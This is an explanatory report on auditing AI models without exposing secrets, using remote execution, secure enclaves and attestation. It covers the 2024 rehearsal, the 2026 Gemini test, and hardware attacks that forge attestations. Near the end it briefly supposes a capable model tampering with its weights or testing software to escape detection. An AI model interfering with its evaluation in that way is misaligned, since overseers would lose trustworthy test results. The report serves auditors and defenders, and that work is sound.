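The program ranked documents by TF-IDF, a standard measure that gives a document a high score if it often uses a word that few other documents contain. In a common version, the score is the number of times the word appears in the document multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the total number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. With base-10 logarithms, each use of a word found in 20 of 200,000 documents adds 4 to a document's score, while each use of a word found in half of them adds 0.3.

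The search flagged roughly 60 documents. The organisers knew which documents were about the three agents, so they could measure how well the search had worked.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

EleutherAI suggests that "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways than the other two names. Many of the missed documents described products and laboratory reagents. The auditor could not have foreseen this from mock data, which shows how the dataset is organised but not how its authors write.

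EleutherAI argues, partly correctly, that the search did not need to be perfect because the aim was a yes-or-no answer. If the search had a 57% chance of finding each influenza document independently, it would find none about 1.5% of the time in a dataset containing five, and 43% of the time in a dataset containing one. Real misses are also unlikely to be independent, because a search that misses one reagent catalogue will probably miss others.

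False alarms are a bigger problem. Of every 100 documents that the search flagged for RSV, 89 were irrelevant, so it could easily return a "yes" for a dataset with nothing relevant in it. Someone has to read the flagged documents to check, and in this arrangement only the developer can. EleutherAI suggests that the developer could release a small sample to the auditor. It also advises auditors to measure how well their method works before they submit it, which they could do on public text with known examples.

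The project took several months, including the time spent designing the demonstration, so a second audit with the same software might go faster. But EleutherAI was a willing partner with no commercial secrets at stake. A company's lawyers and security staff could easily add more time than reusing the software saves.

### Where these methods fit

Remote execution and federated evaluation suit audits in which the test itself is not secret. Three kinds seem most promising:

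| Audit | What the auditor sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: does it contain dangerous or unlicensed material? | A search program | Counts, and perhaps a sample of documents |
| Usage logs: how often does a chatbot help people who ask about cyberattacks? | A program that classifies and counts conversations | Rates for each month or type of request |
| A hosted medical model: does it work at every hospital that plans to use it? | The test containers, with the model behind an API or in an enclave | Scores for each hospital |

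EleutherAI suggests the same procedure could extend to a model's weights and internal signals. An auditor studying usage logs would also need to limit how detailed the results are, since a count for a rare type of request could point to one customer.

The review is a serious problem when the test is secret. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether its 1,000 biology prompts have leaked into the developer's training data. An ordinary search program would have to contain the prompts, which would reveal them to the developer. The auditor could send hashes instead, but hashes match only exact copies, so changing one comma in a prompt would hide it. Any matches would also show the developer which documents in its data belong to the test.

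The review also gives the owner a veto, which the owner could use to avoid an embarrassing question. In the EleutherAI audit, the owner could have stopped the process before the program ran or after seeing the results. Hospitals on MedPerf can also stop it at either point, and some benchmarks let developers decide whether to share their models' scores. If participants withhold bad results, the published average will be too high. The auditor should list the planned runs in advance and report how many the owner refused, how many results the owner withheld, and the reasons given. MedPerf's server records which models and datasets belong to each benchmark, which would help to reveal missing results.

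The most serious weakness is that the data's owner can tamper with the test. A developer could delete the 60 incriminating documents before the search, search only part of the data, or make up the results. EleutherAI leaves to future work the problem of giving the auditor strong evidence that the test ran as specified and on the promised data.

A hash that the developer registered before the audit would show whether the dataset had changed since then. But if the search runs on the developer's own computers, the auditor has to trust the developer to calculate the hash honestly and to search the same files. Running the search in an enclave would remove much of the need for that trust, though the auditor would still need separate evidence that the developer had trained its model on those files.

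## Running a secret test on a secret model inside an enclave

An enclave can keep both the weights and the prompts secret during a test, even though the model has to process the prompts to answer them. In the biology test, the two parties would load the 1,000 prompts and the developer's weights into a computer that neither could look into, and only the agreed results would come out. Before sending anything, each party needs evidence that the machine is a genuine enclave and that its software won't leak the prompts or the weights.

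### How an enclave shows what it is running

The owner of an ordinary computer can read anything in its memory and can run a different program from the one a customer asked for. Trask and colleagues explain how Intel and AMD processors make both much harder.

The manufacturer builds unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Someone could forge the statements if the secret numbers leaked or if the manufacturer mishandled the keys it signs certificates with.

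The chip creates a second key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it saves to disk. An engineer at the cloud company who inspected the memory or disk should find only scrambled data, although researchers have broken some earlier enclaves with hardware attacks.

Encryption is no help if the program inside the enclave sends the prompts to someone. The auditor therefore needs to know exactly which software is running, and attestation provides this information. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The firmware does this for the operating system, the operating system does it for the software that runs containers, and so on up to the testing program. Engineers call these hashes measurements.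 A common way to combine them is to keep a running value and update it at each layer:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next layer)

If someone changes one line of the operating system, its hash changes, and so does every running value after it. Programs that load later can only add to the chain, so they cannot restore the value the auditor expects. The chip signs the measurements in a statement called the attestation.

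The auditor's computer first checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate. A dishonest host could replay an old statement from a legitimate enclave, so the auditor sends a fresh random number with each request and checks that the signed statement includes it. The auditor then compares the measurements with the expected values.

The statement also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The auditor uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read. Without this step, the host could show the auditor a genuine statement from one machine and divert the prompts to another.

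The parties release their secrets only after these checks. They can automate the release, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. The developer can keep the encrypted weights in ordinary storage and leave the decryption key with a service that releases it only to an enclave with the right attestation.

### Where the expected measurements come from

A measurement is a long number that means nothing by itself. To make it useful, programmers publish the software's source code and ensure that building it, or turning it into a working program, always produces exactly the same file. The auditor, or a specialist it asks, can then read the code, build it and calculate the measurement that an enclave running that code should report. If even one honest builder publishes a different value, everyone will know that something is wrong.

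This does not work for the lowest layers, which are the chip maker's secret code. The auditor has to trust Intel or AMD for those, but it already relies on the same company's key to sign the attestation. The statement shows which version of this code the chip is running, so the auditor can reject versions with known flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, uses measurements in the same way. Trask and colleagues add that the chip maker's code is the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot give one auditor a weakened version.

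Attestation covers only what is measured, and some vulnerabilities in enclave systems come from inputs left out of the measurements, any of which can give an attacker a way in. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that it found several vulnerabilities in an enclave system that Meta had built to summarise WhatsApp messages. The firm found them before launch, and Meta fixed them.

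Approved software can also include features that expose the data in an enclave. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers on many machines, lets an administrator open a command line inside an enclave and read the data there. Every measurement would still match, because the feature is part of the approved software. The paper's remedy is to release secrets only to one measured program, not to everything in the enclave, and to disable the functions that copy its memory. Trask and colleagues similarly call for an operating system without a keyboard, screen or remote login.

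A language model usually also needs a graphics processor (GPU), a separate device with its own memory. An enclave can extend to Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs. Software in the processor's enclave sends the GPU a random number, the GPU returns a signed statement containing measurements, and a checking program compares those measurements with reference values from Nvidia. The two chips then set up a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them.

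Schambach and colleagues found that checking both chips took about 1.2 seconds. But they had to skip some of the checks, because their Intel machine was a pre-production model and the open-source checking program did not recognise all of the H200's measurements. An auditor should ask which checks the software skips, since it could report "attestation passed" after either a full or a partial check.

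### Sharing one enclave between two parties

Manufacturers designed enclaves for a customer who distrusts the owner of the computer, but an audit involves two customers who also distrust each other. They can still share an enclave if they first agree on everything it will do. The two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer could start an enclave with a short program that accepts two bank balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Each would read the program, check the attestation and then enter their own balance.

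The party that rents the enclave has one extra power, which is to switch it off. Switching it off would not reveal the other party's secrets, but a developer could do so to abandon a test and start again with a different model. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which a leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best one's score. An enclave would not have prevented this, so the specification still needs its rule on repeat runs.

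The millionaires could read the whole program, but a developer may refuse to show the auditor the code that runs its model, because the code reveals the architecture. The auditor may also want to hide its scoring program. If both parties hide their code, neither can tell whether the other's program will leak its secrets.

Trask and colleagues' solution works because even a very secret program consists of ordinary operations. The code for a language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers with functions from public libraries such as PyTorch, though the order in which the developer uses those functions may be secret. The parties can therefore agree on an allow-list of functions that only calculate and cannot contact the network or write data anywhere that would send it out of the enclave.

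Suppose the developer wants to hide 60 of its program's 500 lines. The tool syft-restrict checks that those 60 lines use only functions on the allow-list. The auditor reads the other 440 lines, sees where the gaps are, and receives confirmation from the enclave that the hidden lines passed the check. The developer can review the auditor's program in the same way. An earlier academic paper, *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, addresses the same problem of checking a hidden program without exposing its code.

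An allow-list protects the developer less than it protects the auditor. The model's answers go to the auditor, so the developer's hidden code has no obvious way to send the prompts back to the developer if it cannot contact the network. But the auditor receives the result of its own hidden code, which could encode some of the weights in a score using only addition and multiplication. The developer therefore also needs limits on the size and form of the results, such as the whole-number totals in the biology test.

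The allow-list also does not show that the hidden code does what its owner promised. Sixty lines of permitted arithmetic could make the model more cautious than the version on sale. To rule this out, the auditor would need separate evidence that the enclave loaded the same weights and code that customers use.

### The 2024 rehearsal with stand-ins

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first attempt to carry out this process with two organisations. OpenMined ran it in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic acted as the developer and supplied GPT-2, a small, public language model, in place of its own models, while the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, to represent secret prompts.

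Each organisation set up its own computers with PySyft and loaded its real asset and a mock version. They placed the enclave on a Microsoft cloud machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, and changed their firewall rules so the three sites could connect. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions and submitted it with rules for what could go in and out. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then collected the real assets, ran the test, sent the results only to the researcher, deleted what remained and shut down.

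Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The other 96% of the time was spent on human work, such as writing and approving the test.

Even that was a best case, because nobody had real secrets to lose, the test had five rows, and everyone who had to approve it was present. The organisers had also planned to judge the rehearsal by how long each organisation took to get internal approval, but they give no figure. At a company with a valuable model, lawyers and security staff could easily need weeks.

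The rehearsal left visible the model's architecture and the test code, which both sides had to read in full before signing. The enclave hid only the weights and the data, which in this case were already public. OpenMined acknowledged afterwards that it had yet to achieve the central aim of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

### The Gemini test

On 27 August 2026, Google announced the first tests with real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

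| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and cloud host | Google | Google |
| Auditor | AVERI | Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Owner of the prompts | MLCommons | Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Subject | Weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime | Harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Software for approvals | OpenMined's PySyft | OpenMined's PySyft |

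The prompts in the first test came from AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons keeps some of its prompts in reserve, and no model had processed the ones that AVERI used. The suppliers who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and the prompts had not been shared widely even within the working groups that defined the hazards. If the enclave kept these prompts secret, MLCommons can use them again.

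The first test ran on a single machine in Google's Confidential Space, with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The auditor gathers the prompts and the test code. They confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it with an approved operating system and PySyft.
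3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the prompts. If the model has a standard interface, they can skip this step.
5. Each party uploads its secrets and its code, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each reads what it can of the other's code, checks that the hidden parts use only functions on the allow-list, and approves or refuses.
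7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party or parties they have agreed on.

The secrets enter the enclave in step 5, before anyone approves the code in step 6. The parties rely on PySyft to run nothing until both have agreed, so they need to check PySyft itself in step 3.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined says that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers in either test. The general design sends the auditor only summary figures, but here AVERI received the answers themselves, so it could keep its grading away from Google and check individual answers. A developer might be less willing to release every answer from a version without safeguards, because some could be dangerous.

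Neither the announcement by Isaac and colleagues nor the technical report by Trask and colleagues gives any safety scores. The technical report also omits the number of prompts and the running time. The scores may be missing because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from AILuminate prompts unless the results come from an official test. That rule would not explain the missing scores from Singapore's test, which used the institute's own prompts.

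The public therefore knows that the parties completed the tests, but not how the model did. It also has only the participants' account of how well the secrecy worked. Half of the technical report's 30 authors are affiliated with Google, including Andrew Trask, who is also at OpenMined, and the rest come from the other participants. The report openly describes the weak points, but an outside security team, such as the one from Trail of Bits that found the flaws in WhatsApp's system, has a different incentive.

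### What the auditor's secrecy rested on

In the ideal arrangement, the cloud host and the chip maker could read the prompts only by conspiring. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three exceptions in the Gemini test, all of which required AVERI to trust Google more.

The first concerns the code that ran the model. To use the allow-list fully, Google would have had to rebuild this code from functions in open-source libraries. The project's engineers decided this was too much work and kept some of Google's own functions, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check all of it against the list. The team told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. But this code had to handle the prompts in readable form because the model could not answer them otherwise.

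The second exception is the operating system. Google publishes its source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated its build process. But the build requires Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. An auditor can read the source code and check a measurement against Google's published value, but cannot independently confirm that the value corresponds to that code.

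The third is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI was partly relying on Google to confirm that Google's machine was running the right software.

| Part of the system | Who supplied it | What AVERI could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and its built-in key | Intel | Intel's security |
| GPU and its built-in key | Nvidia | Nvidia's security |
| Building, machines and network | Google | Memory encryption, if the rest of the system was sound |
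| Operating system | Google | Open source code and an outside check of the build process, but no identical rebuild |
| Signing and checking the attestation | Google | Google's honesty and security |
| Software for approvals | OpenMined | OpenMined's work and its own review |
| Code that ran Gemini | Google | Partial inspection, then Google's honesty |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that, as a general rule, a data owner who cannot audit the program that processes the data has to trust the model's developer as well as the cloud host. In this test, Google was both. If Google had been determined to read the prompts, it might have hidden a function in its model code that sent them out, or issued a false attestation for a different machine. Neither would have required Intel or Nvidia to take part.

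Google's model server exchanged messages with the other programs through a local channel inside the machine, so it did not need a network connection. This is somewhat reassuring, but a program that uses a local channel can also open a network connection unless something prevents it.

The enclave probably protected the prompts better than a promise not to keep them would have, because a promise does little to prevent accidents such as a forgotten log. An engineer with routine access to Google's machines would have seen only encrypted data. Someone would probably have had to plan a leak, and might have left evidence in the code.

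 An accident was still possible, because software that serves models commonly records errors and timings, and AVERI could not check all of Google's.

This was a sensible bargain for a first trial, but it would be a poor one for the government laboratory's 100 biology prompts, which could be dangerous for years if they leaked. For those, the auditor could ask for the following changes:

- A different company should host the enclave. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect, since it ran on Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft was neither the developer nor the auditor.
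- The auditor, or someone it chooses, should check the chip maker's signature directly.
- The builders should separate the signing step from the rest of the build, so that outsiders can reproduce everything except the signature.
- If the developer cannot open its model code to inspection, software that the auditor has inspected should cut that code off from the network. The hidden code could then read the prompts but would have no direct way to send them anywhere.

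The last change is probably the most valuable, because it would protect the prompts without requiring the developer to rewrite its code.

### The cost of human approval

Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now coordinating people, especially on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing. The 2024 rehearsal supports this, although the team has not published a comparable breakdown of the time spent on the Gemini test.

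Participants in the rehearsal also found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. The Gemini team has adopted this as a long-term goal.

A lock icon would save time, but someone would have to decide when it appears. For websites, browser makers decide which organisations may issue certificates. For audits, a trusted body would have to keep a list of approved software and its measurements, and remove versions when researchers found flaws in them. The icon could also mislead people, because an attestation does not mean that the software is safe, just as a browser's lock does not mean that the website is honest. Even if the Gemini test had displayed an icon, AVERI would still have needed to know about the three exceptions.

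Reusing approved code may be a more practical way to save time. If the auditor runs the same test program on ten models, each developer has to review the full program only once, and after that only the changes. The measurements make this easy to enforce, because any change to the program changes its hash.

### How much an enclave slows the model

The technical report puts the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%. Google and its partners did not measure this in the Gemini test but cite a 2023 article by Nvidia, which sells the hardware. The account of the 2024 rehearsal also gives a figure of under 5% without measuring it.

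Other groups have measured very different overheads. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports a delay of just under 1% for a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and long prompts. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report 6.7% for a much larger model, GLM-5.1. They work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services, and describe tests that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran on Tinfoil's platform. Schambach and colleagues found far larger overheads with a small model and short prompts.

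| Reported by | Model and hardware | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Hazy Research | 32 billion parameters, prompts of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | Just under 1% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | About 744 billion parameters, eight H200 GPUs | 6.7% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, one H200 GPU, prompts of 128 tokens | 35% to 63% |

The studies measured speed in different ways, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the pattern makes sense. The GPU runs at nearly full speed inside an enclave. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between the GPU and the main processor, which McCann-Sayles and Verma compare to a toll at a border. A large model with a long prompt does more calculation per transfer than a small model with a short prompt, so encryption slows it proportionally less. Schambach and colleagues found that the overhead tended to fall, from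 63% to 35%, as the GPU handled more requests at once, up to 64.

An auditor with 1,000 prompts can send them in large batches, and so should expect an overhead towards the lower end of the range for the model being tested. Even the worst figure, 63%, would add only 38 minutes to a test that took an hour without an enclave, much less than the time people would spend on approvals. The overhead could matter more in tests that read the model's internal signals, where McCann-Sayles and Verma report about 33% for GLM-5.1.

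### From one GPU to many machines

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is one of the smaller models in its series, though Google, OpenMined and AVERI describe it as "frontier class". According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the series, the models of Flash size and below were trained partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Flash Lite fitted entirely on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

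A model with a trillion parameters would not fit. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, which would require at least 13 such GPUs, not counting the memory needed for calculations. Eight of the newer H200s have about 1,128 gigabytes in total, enough for GLM-5.1's 744 billion parameters at one byte each. The GLM-5.1 trial shows that an enclave can cover a very large model on one group of eight GPUs. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need many machines, and their next milestone is a test on such a cluster.

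On a cluster, the GPUs constantly exchange partial results. Someone who could read this traffic might learn about both the prompts and the model, so every link needs encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of these links out of their design guide. The organisers of the 2024 rehearsal warn that even when the messages are encrypted, their timing could reveal proprietary details of a model.

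The parties would also have to check every machine, because one false enclave could expose whatever passed through it. At 1.2 seconds each, checking 100 machines one after another would take two minutes. The parties would find it harder to make sure that no machine joined or changed after the check, and to agree on who pays for a large cluster while the reviewers read the code.

The exception for uninspected code could also grow. Running a model on many machines takes more software than running it on one GPU, and developers regard much of that software as a trade secret. Rebuilding Flash Lite's code from open-source functions was already too much work, and doing the same for the largest Gemini model would presumably be harder. Trask and colleagues hope to use a method called deferred execution, which would let the auditor submit a test without seeing the model's architecture. That would protect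 the developer's secrets, but the auditor would still need a way to contain the code it could not read.

The hardware may also differ from what customers use. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, the company trained the model on its own chips (TPUs), whereas the enclave test used an Nvidia GPU. Moving a model to another kind of chip can slightly change its answers. An auditor could test for this by sending harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers.

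Developers have their own reasons to solve these problems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a RAND report on protecting weights strongly recommends enclaves to protect models with dangerous capabilities from theft by states and other well-equipped attackers. Google Cloud already combines Intel's enclaves with Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service that handles users' AI requests. If a developer routinely served its main model from enclaves, an auditor could run its test on that same system instead of one built specially for the audit.

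Another difficulty is that a more capable model might try to interfere with the test. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its weights or the testing software, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the test would stop immediately. The measurements they describe would not be enough for this, because each layer measures the next only as it loads. The enclave would also need software that kept measuring during the test and could stop it. Schambach and colleagues' system can measure a program while it runs, but they tested it on ordinary workloads, not on a model trying to escape detection.

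## Judging how far an enclave can be trusted

An enclave protects a test only if its hardware works as the manufacturer says. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke these protections by reading memory that should have been unreadable, extracting the keys that sign attestations, and obtaining valid attestations for software that a machine was not running. Some of these attacks require someone to open the machine, which is unlikely to happen to a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company but is a much bigger risk for an auditor whose test runs in the developer's own data centre.

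### The breaks of 2025 and 2026

The cheapest attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between the processor and a memory module. They exploit the weaker encryption that server chips use in order to cover more memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's older enclaves for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could cover only 512 megabytes. Intel's server chips can cover a terabyte because they use a simpler method, which always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore learn about the data from repetitions.

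Using under $1,000 of equipment, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all its security updates. Anyone with such a key can sign false attestations for any computer. They also passed Nvidia's check while running programs on an unprotected GPU, by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer. This worked without breaking Nvidia's chip because nothing reliably tied its attestation to the machine being checked.

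That interposer could only read the data passing through it. For *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built one from $159 of parts that makes memory discard new data, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. They compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, whose owner cannot tell that the latest line is missing. On Intel machines, they could start an enclave with software they chose, give it the measurement of a legitimate program, and pass attestation. An optional Intel setting would stop attackers from tampering with someone else's enclave in this way, but not from forging the attestation of their own.

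Other attacks need no interposer. Tom's Hardware describes an attack called Fabricked, in which a malicious host reads an AMD enclave's memory and forges its attestations without physical access. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two more attacks on AMD chips. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, though the researchers tried it on only one processor. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from an older AMD chip, EPYC Milan, using only software.

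| Attack | Chips | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel and AMD, with older DDR4 memory | Physical access; under €50 of parts | Reach protected memory | Both companies call it out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel and AMD, with current DDR5 memory | Physical access; under $1,000 of equipment | Forge Intel attestations; extract keys from an AMD enclave | Both call it out of scope |
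| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD | Control of the host's software | Read memory; forge attestations | AMD issued a fix |
| Shen and Qin's attack, May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware | Forge attestations for any firmware version | AMD issued a notice about part of the attack |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 memory | One brief visit; $159 of parts; control of the host's software | Read memory and forge attestations on Intel; interfere with AMD enclaves | The researchers warned both companies in advance |
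| Mior, November 2026 | AMD | Control of the host's software and BIOS; a plug-in card | Read and change memory; forge attestations | Firmware dated 12 August; update for server makers due in December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD | Control of the host's software | Recover some protected data, including a disk-encryption key | Chip update dated 12 August; update for server makers due in November |

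AMD appears in every row, but this is weak evidence that Intel's chips are safer. AMD published some of its firmware's source code in 2023, and Shen and Qin note that a researcher then found several flaws in it. AMD may have the longer list partly because outsiders can examine more of its work.

Intel and AMD have been much more willing to fix software attacks than physical ones. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that physical attacks are out of scope, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing chips. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) says it is unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

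Some buyers may not know about this exclusion. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The attacks in the table disprove this for the server chips an AI audit would use.

### When the developer owns the building

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, says that their users trust AMD to have built the chip without back doors, to keep its root keys safe and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. They also trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) gives the usual reason for trusting the host, which is that a cloud company would ruin its reputation by attacking machines in its own data centre.

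This is a good reason when the host has thousands of customers and no stake in what any one of them computes. A developer under audit has a stake in the score and may also want to see the test questions. The DDRop attack requires control of the server's software and a few minutes of physical access to the server. An outside criminal would struggle to get either, but a developer that runs its own data centre already has both.

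In the biology test, such a developer could start an enclave whose software copied the 1,000 prompts, and give it the approved program's measurements. The auditor would see a genuine signature, a fresh random number and the expected measurements. The developer could use the same forgery to hide a switch to a more cautious model, so the auditor could not rely on the score either.

Moving the machine to the auditor's office would only reverse the problem, since the auditor could then attack the enclave to copy the weights. Both sides are better off if a third party with no interest in either side's secrets hosts the machine.

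Nothing suggests that Google tampered with the Gemini test, where it was both developer and host. Google researchers helped discover both DDRop and Skyfall. That is a sign of openness, but it also shows that the company employs people who could carry out such attacks. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim of a forged attestation would see nothing wrong.

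### Checks before sending any secrets

The auditor should settle five questions while writing the specification, because a developer will be reluctant to change the hardware later.

| Question | What to ask for | When to refuse or send less sensitive material |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the chips? | The exact models of processor and GPU | A published attack defeats that model and no update stops it |
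| Who can touch the machine? | The building's owner, access records and evidence of the machine's location | The developer controls the building |
| Who signs and checks the attestation? | The chip maker's signature, which the auditor checks with its own software | The auditor has only the host's word |
| Which firmware is acceptable? | A list of minimum versions in the specification | The machine lacks a fix for a relevant attack |
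| Can outsiders read and rebuild the software? | Source code and instructions that reproduce the measurements | Unread code handles the prompts and can reach the network |

A list of firmware versions goes out of date quickly. AMD dated its Mior firmware 12 August but planned to send the full platform update to server makers only in December, and cloud companies then have to install what the server makers supply. An auditor who runs a test on AMD machines that month may well find the fix missing. The version number is no help on EPYC Milan, because Shen and Qin's attack can forge an attestation that shows any version, so the auditor should refuse that chip if the host has any reason to cheat.

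The auditor must also know that its connection ends at the machine it checked. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none of them stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine enclave and diverting the client's data to a malicious one. WhatsApp's private AI system was among those affected. Sakurai argues that an attacker would first need a stolen key to defeat a well-designed connection, which would make trust depend again on who has physical access to the hardware.

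Even a careful check of an enclave leaves some of its software unread. The security firm CENSUS tested Intel processors with Nvidia H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, as in the Gemini test. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* reports that attestation and isolation worked as intended. But the attestation also measured firmware whose source code was unavailable.

There is another gap in verification when a model needs several GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer using a group of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can verify that each GPU is in its protected mode, but cannot yet verify the program that manages the links between the GPUs or how it routes their traffic.

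### What reduces the risk

A neutral host helps most, but the auditor needs evidence that the machine is at the host's site. An ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is, so a developer could run the test in its own building and claim that it ran elsewhere. In Sakurai's remedy, the host signs a certificate containing the unique number of each processor it owns, and the auditor's software checks that number against the one in the attestation. This adds about five milliseconds. It also prevents the use of a key stolen from some other machine, because the host has not signed a certificate for that machine's chip.

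The certificate is worthless if the host is the attacker, a case Sakurai excludes. A registry run by the Proof of Cloud Alliance requires less trust in any one company. Sakurai explains that several independent organisations manage it jointly and can witness a machine's location in person or attach a tamper-evident beacon. A majority of them must approve each new entry. Registering machines this way is slow and expensive for a large cloud company but feasible for an auditor that needs one or two machines for a few days.

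Seals and cameras can do a similar job if someone inspects the machine first. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant an interposer while the equipment is in transit, and a seal applied afterwards would protect the interposer too. The seal should stay in place until the enclave has deleted its secrets. The inspector needs some training to recognise a small extra board.

Running the test on several vendors' hardware makes the score more reliable but puts the prompts and weights at greater risk. Suppose the parties run the biology test on both an Intel and an AMD machine and accept the score only if the two agree. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each machine, the chance of a forged score falls from 5% to 0.25%. But breaking either machine is enough to steal the prompts or weights, so the chance of a leak rises from 5% to 9.75%.

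The actual benefit is probably smaller, because the chances are not independent. DDRop and TEE.fail affect both companies' processors, and both machines might use Nvidia GPUs. The auditor could reduce the extra exposure by sending the 900 less sensitive prompts to both machines and the government laboratory's 100 to only one, but the comparison would then provide no direct evidence about those 100.

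Prompts that lose their value quickly are safer in any enclave. If the auditor writes new questions for each audit and retires them afterwards, a developer that steals them gains little unless it can use them before the test ends. Writing new questions each time is expensive, and it does not protect the laboratory's 100 prompts or the weights, which stay sensitive long after the audit. It also does not prevent a forged score.

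### Whether enclaves are good enough for high stakes

The strongest doubts concern attackers with a state's resources. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers whether enclaves could be used to verify compliance with an international agreement to restrict dangerous AI. The essay came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, but does not necessarily represent the institute's views. Gloria Z calls enclaves "unacceptably vulnerable" for this purpose today, but considers most of the flaws fixable and wants more investment in the technology.

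People who favour using enclaves today reply that an auditor who rejects them must usually rely on the developer's promise not to keep the prompts, because cryptographic proofs are far too slow for most tests of large models. They think an enclave should be judged against that promise, and that a flaw hardly makes it worse than the promise if exploiting the flaw takes a soldering iron and a dishonest employee.

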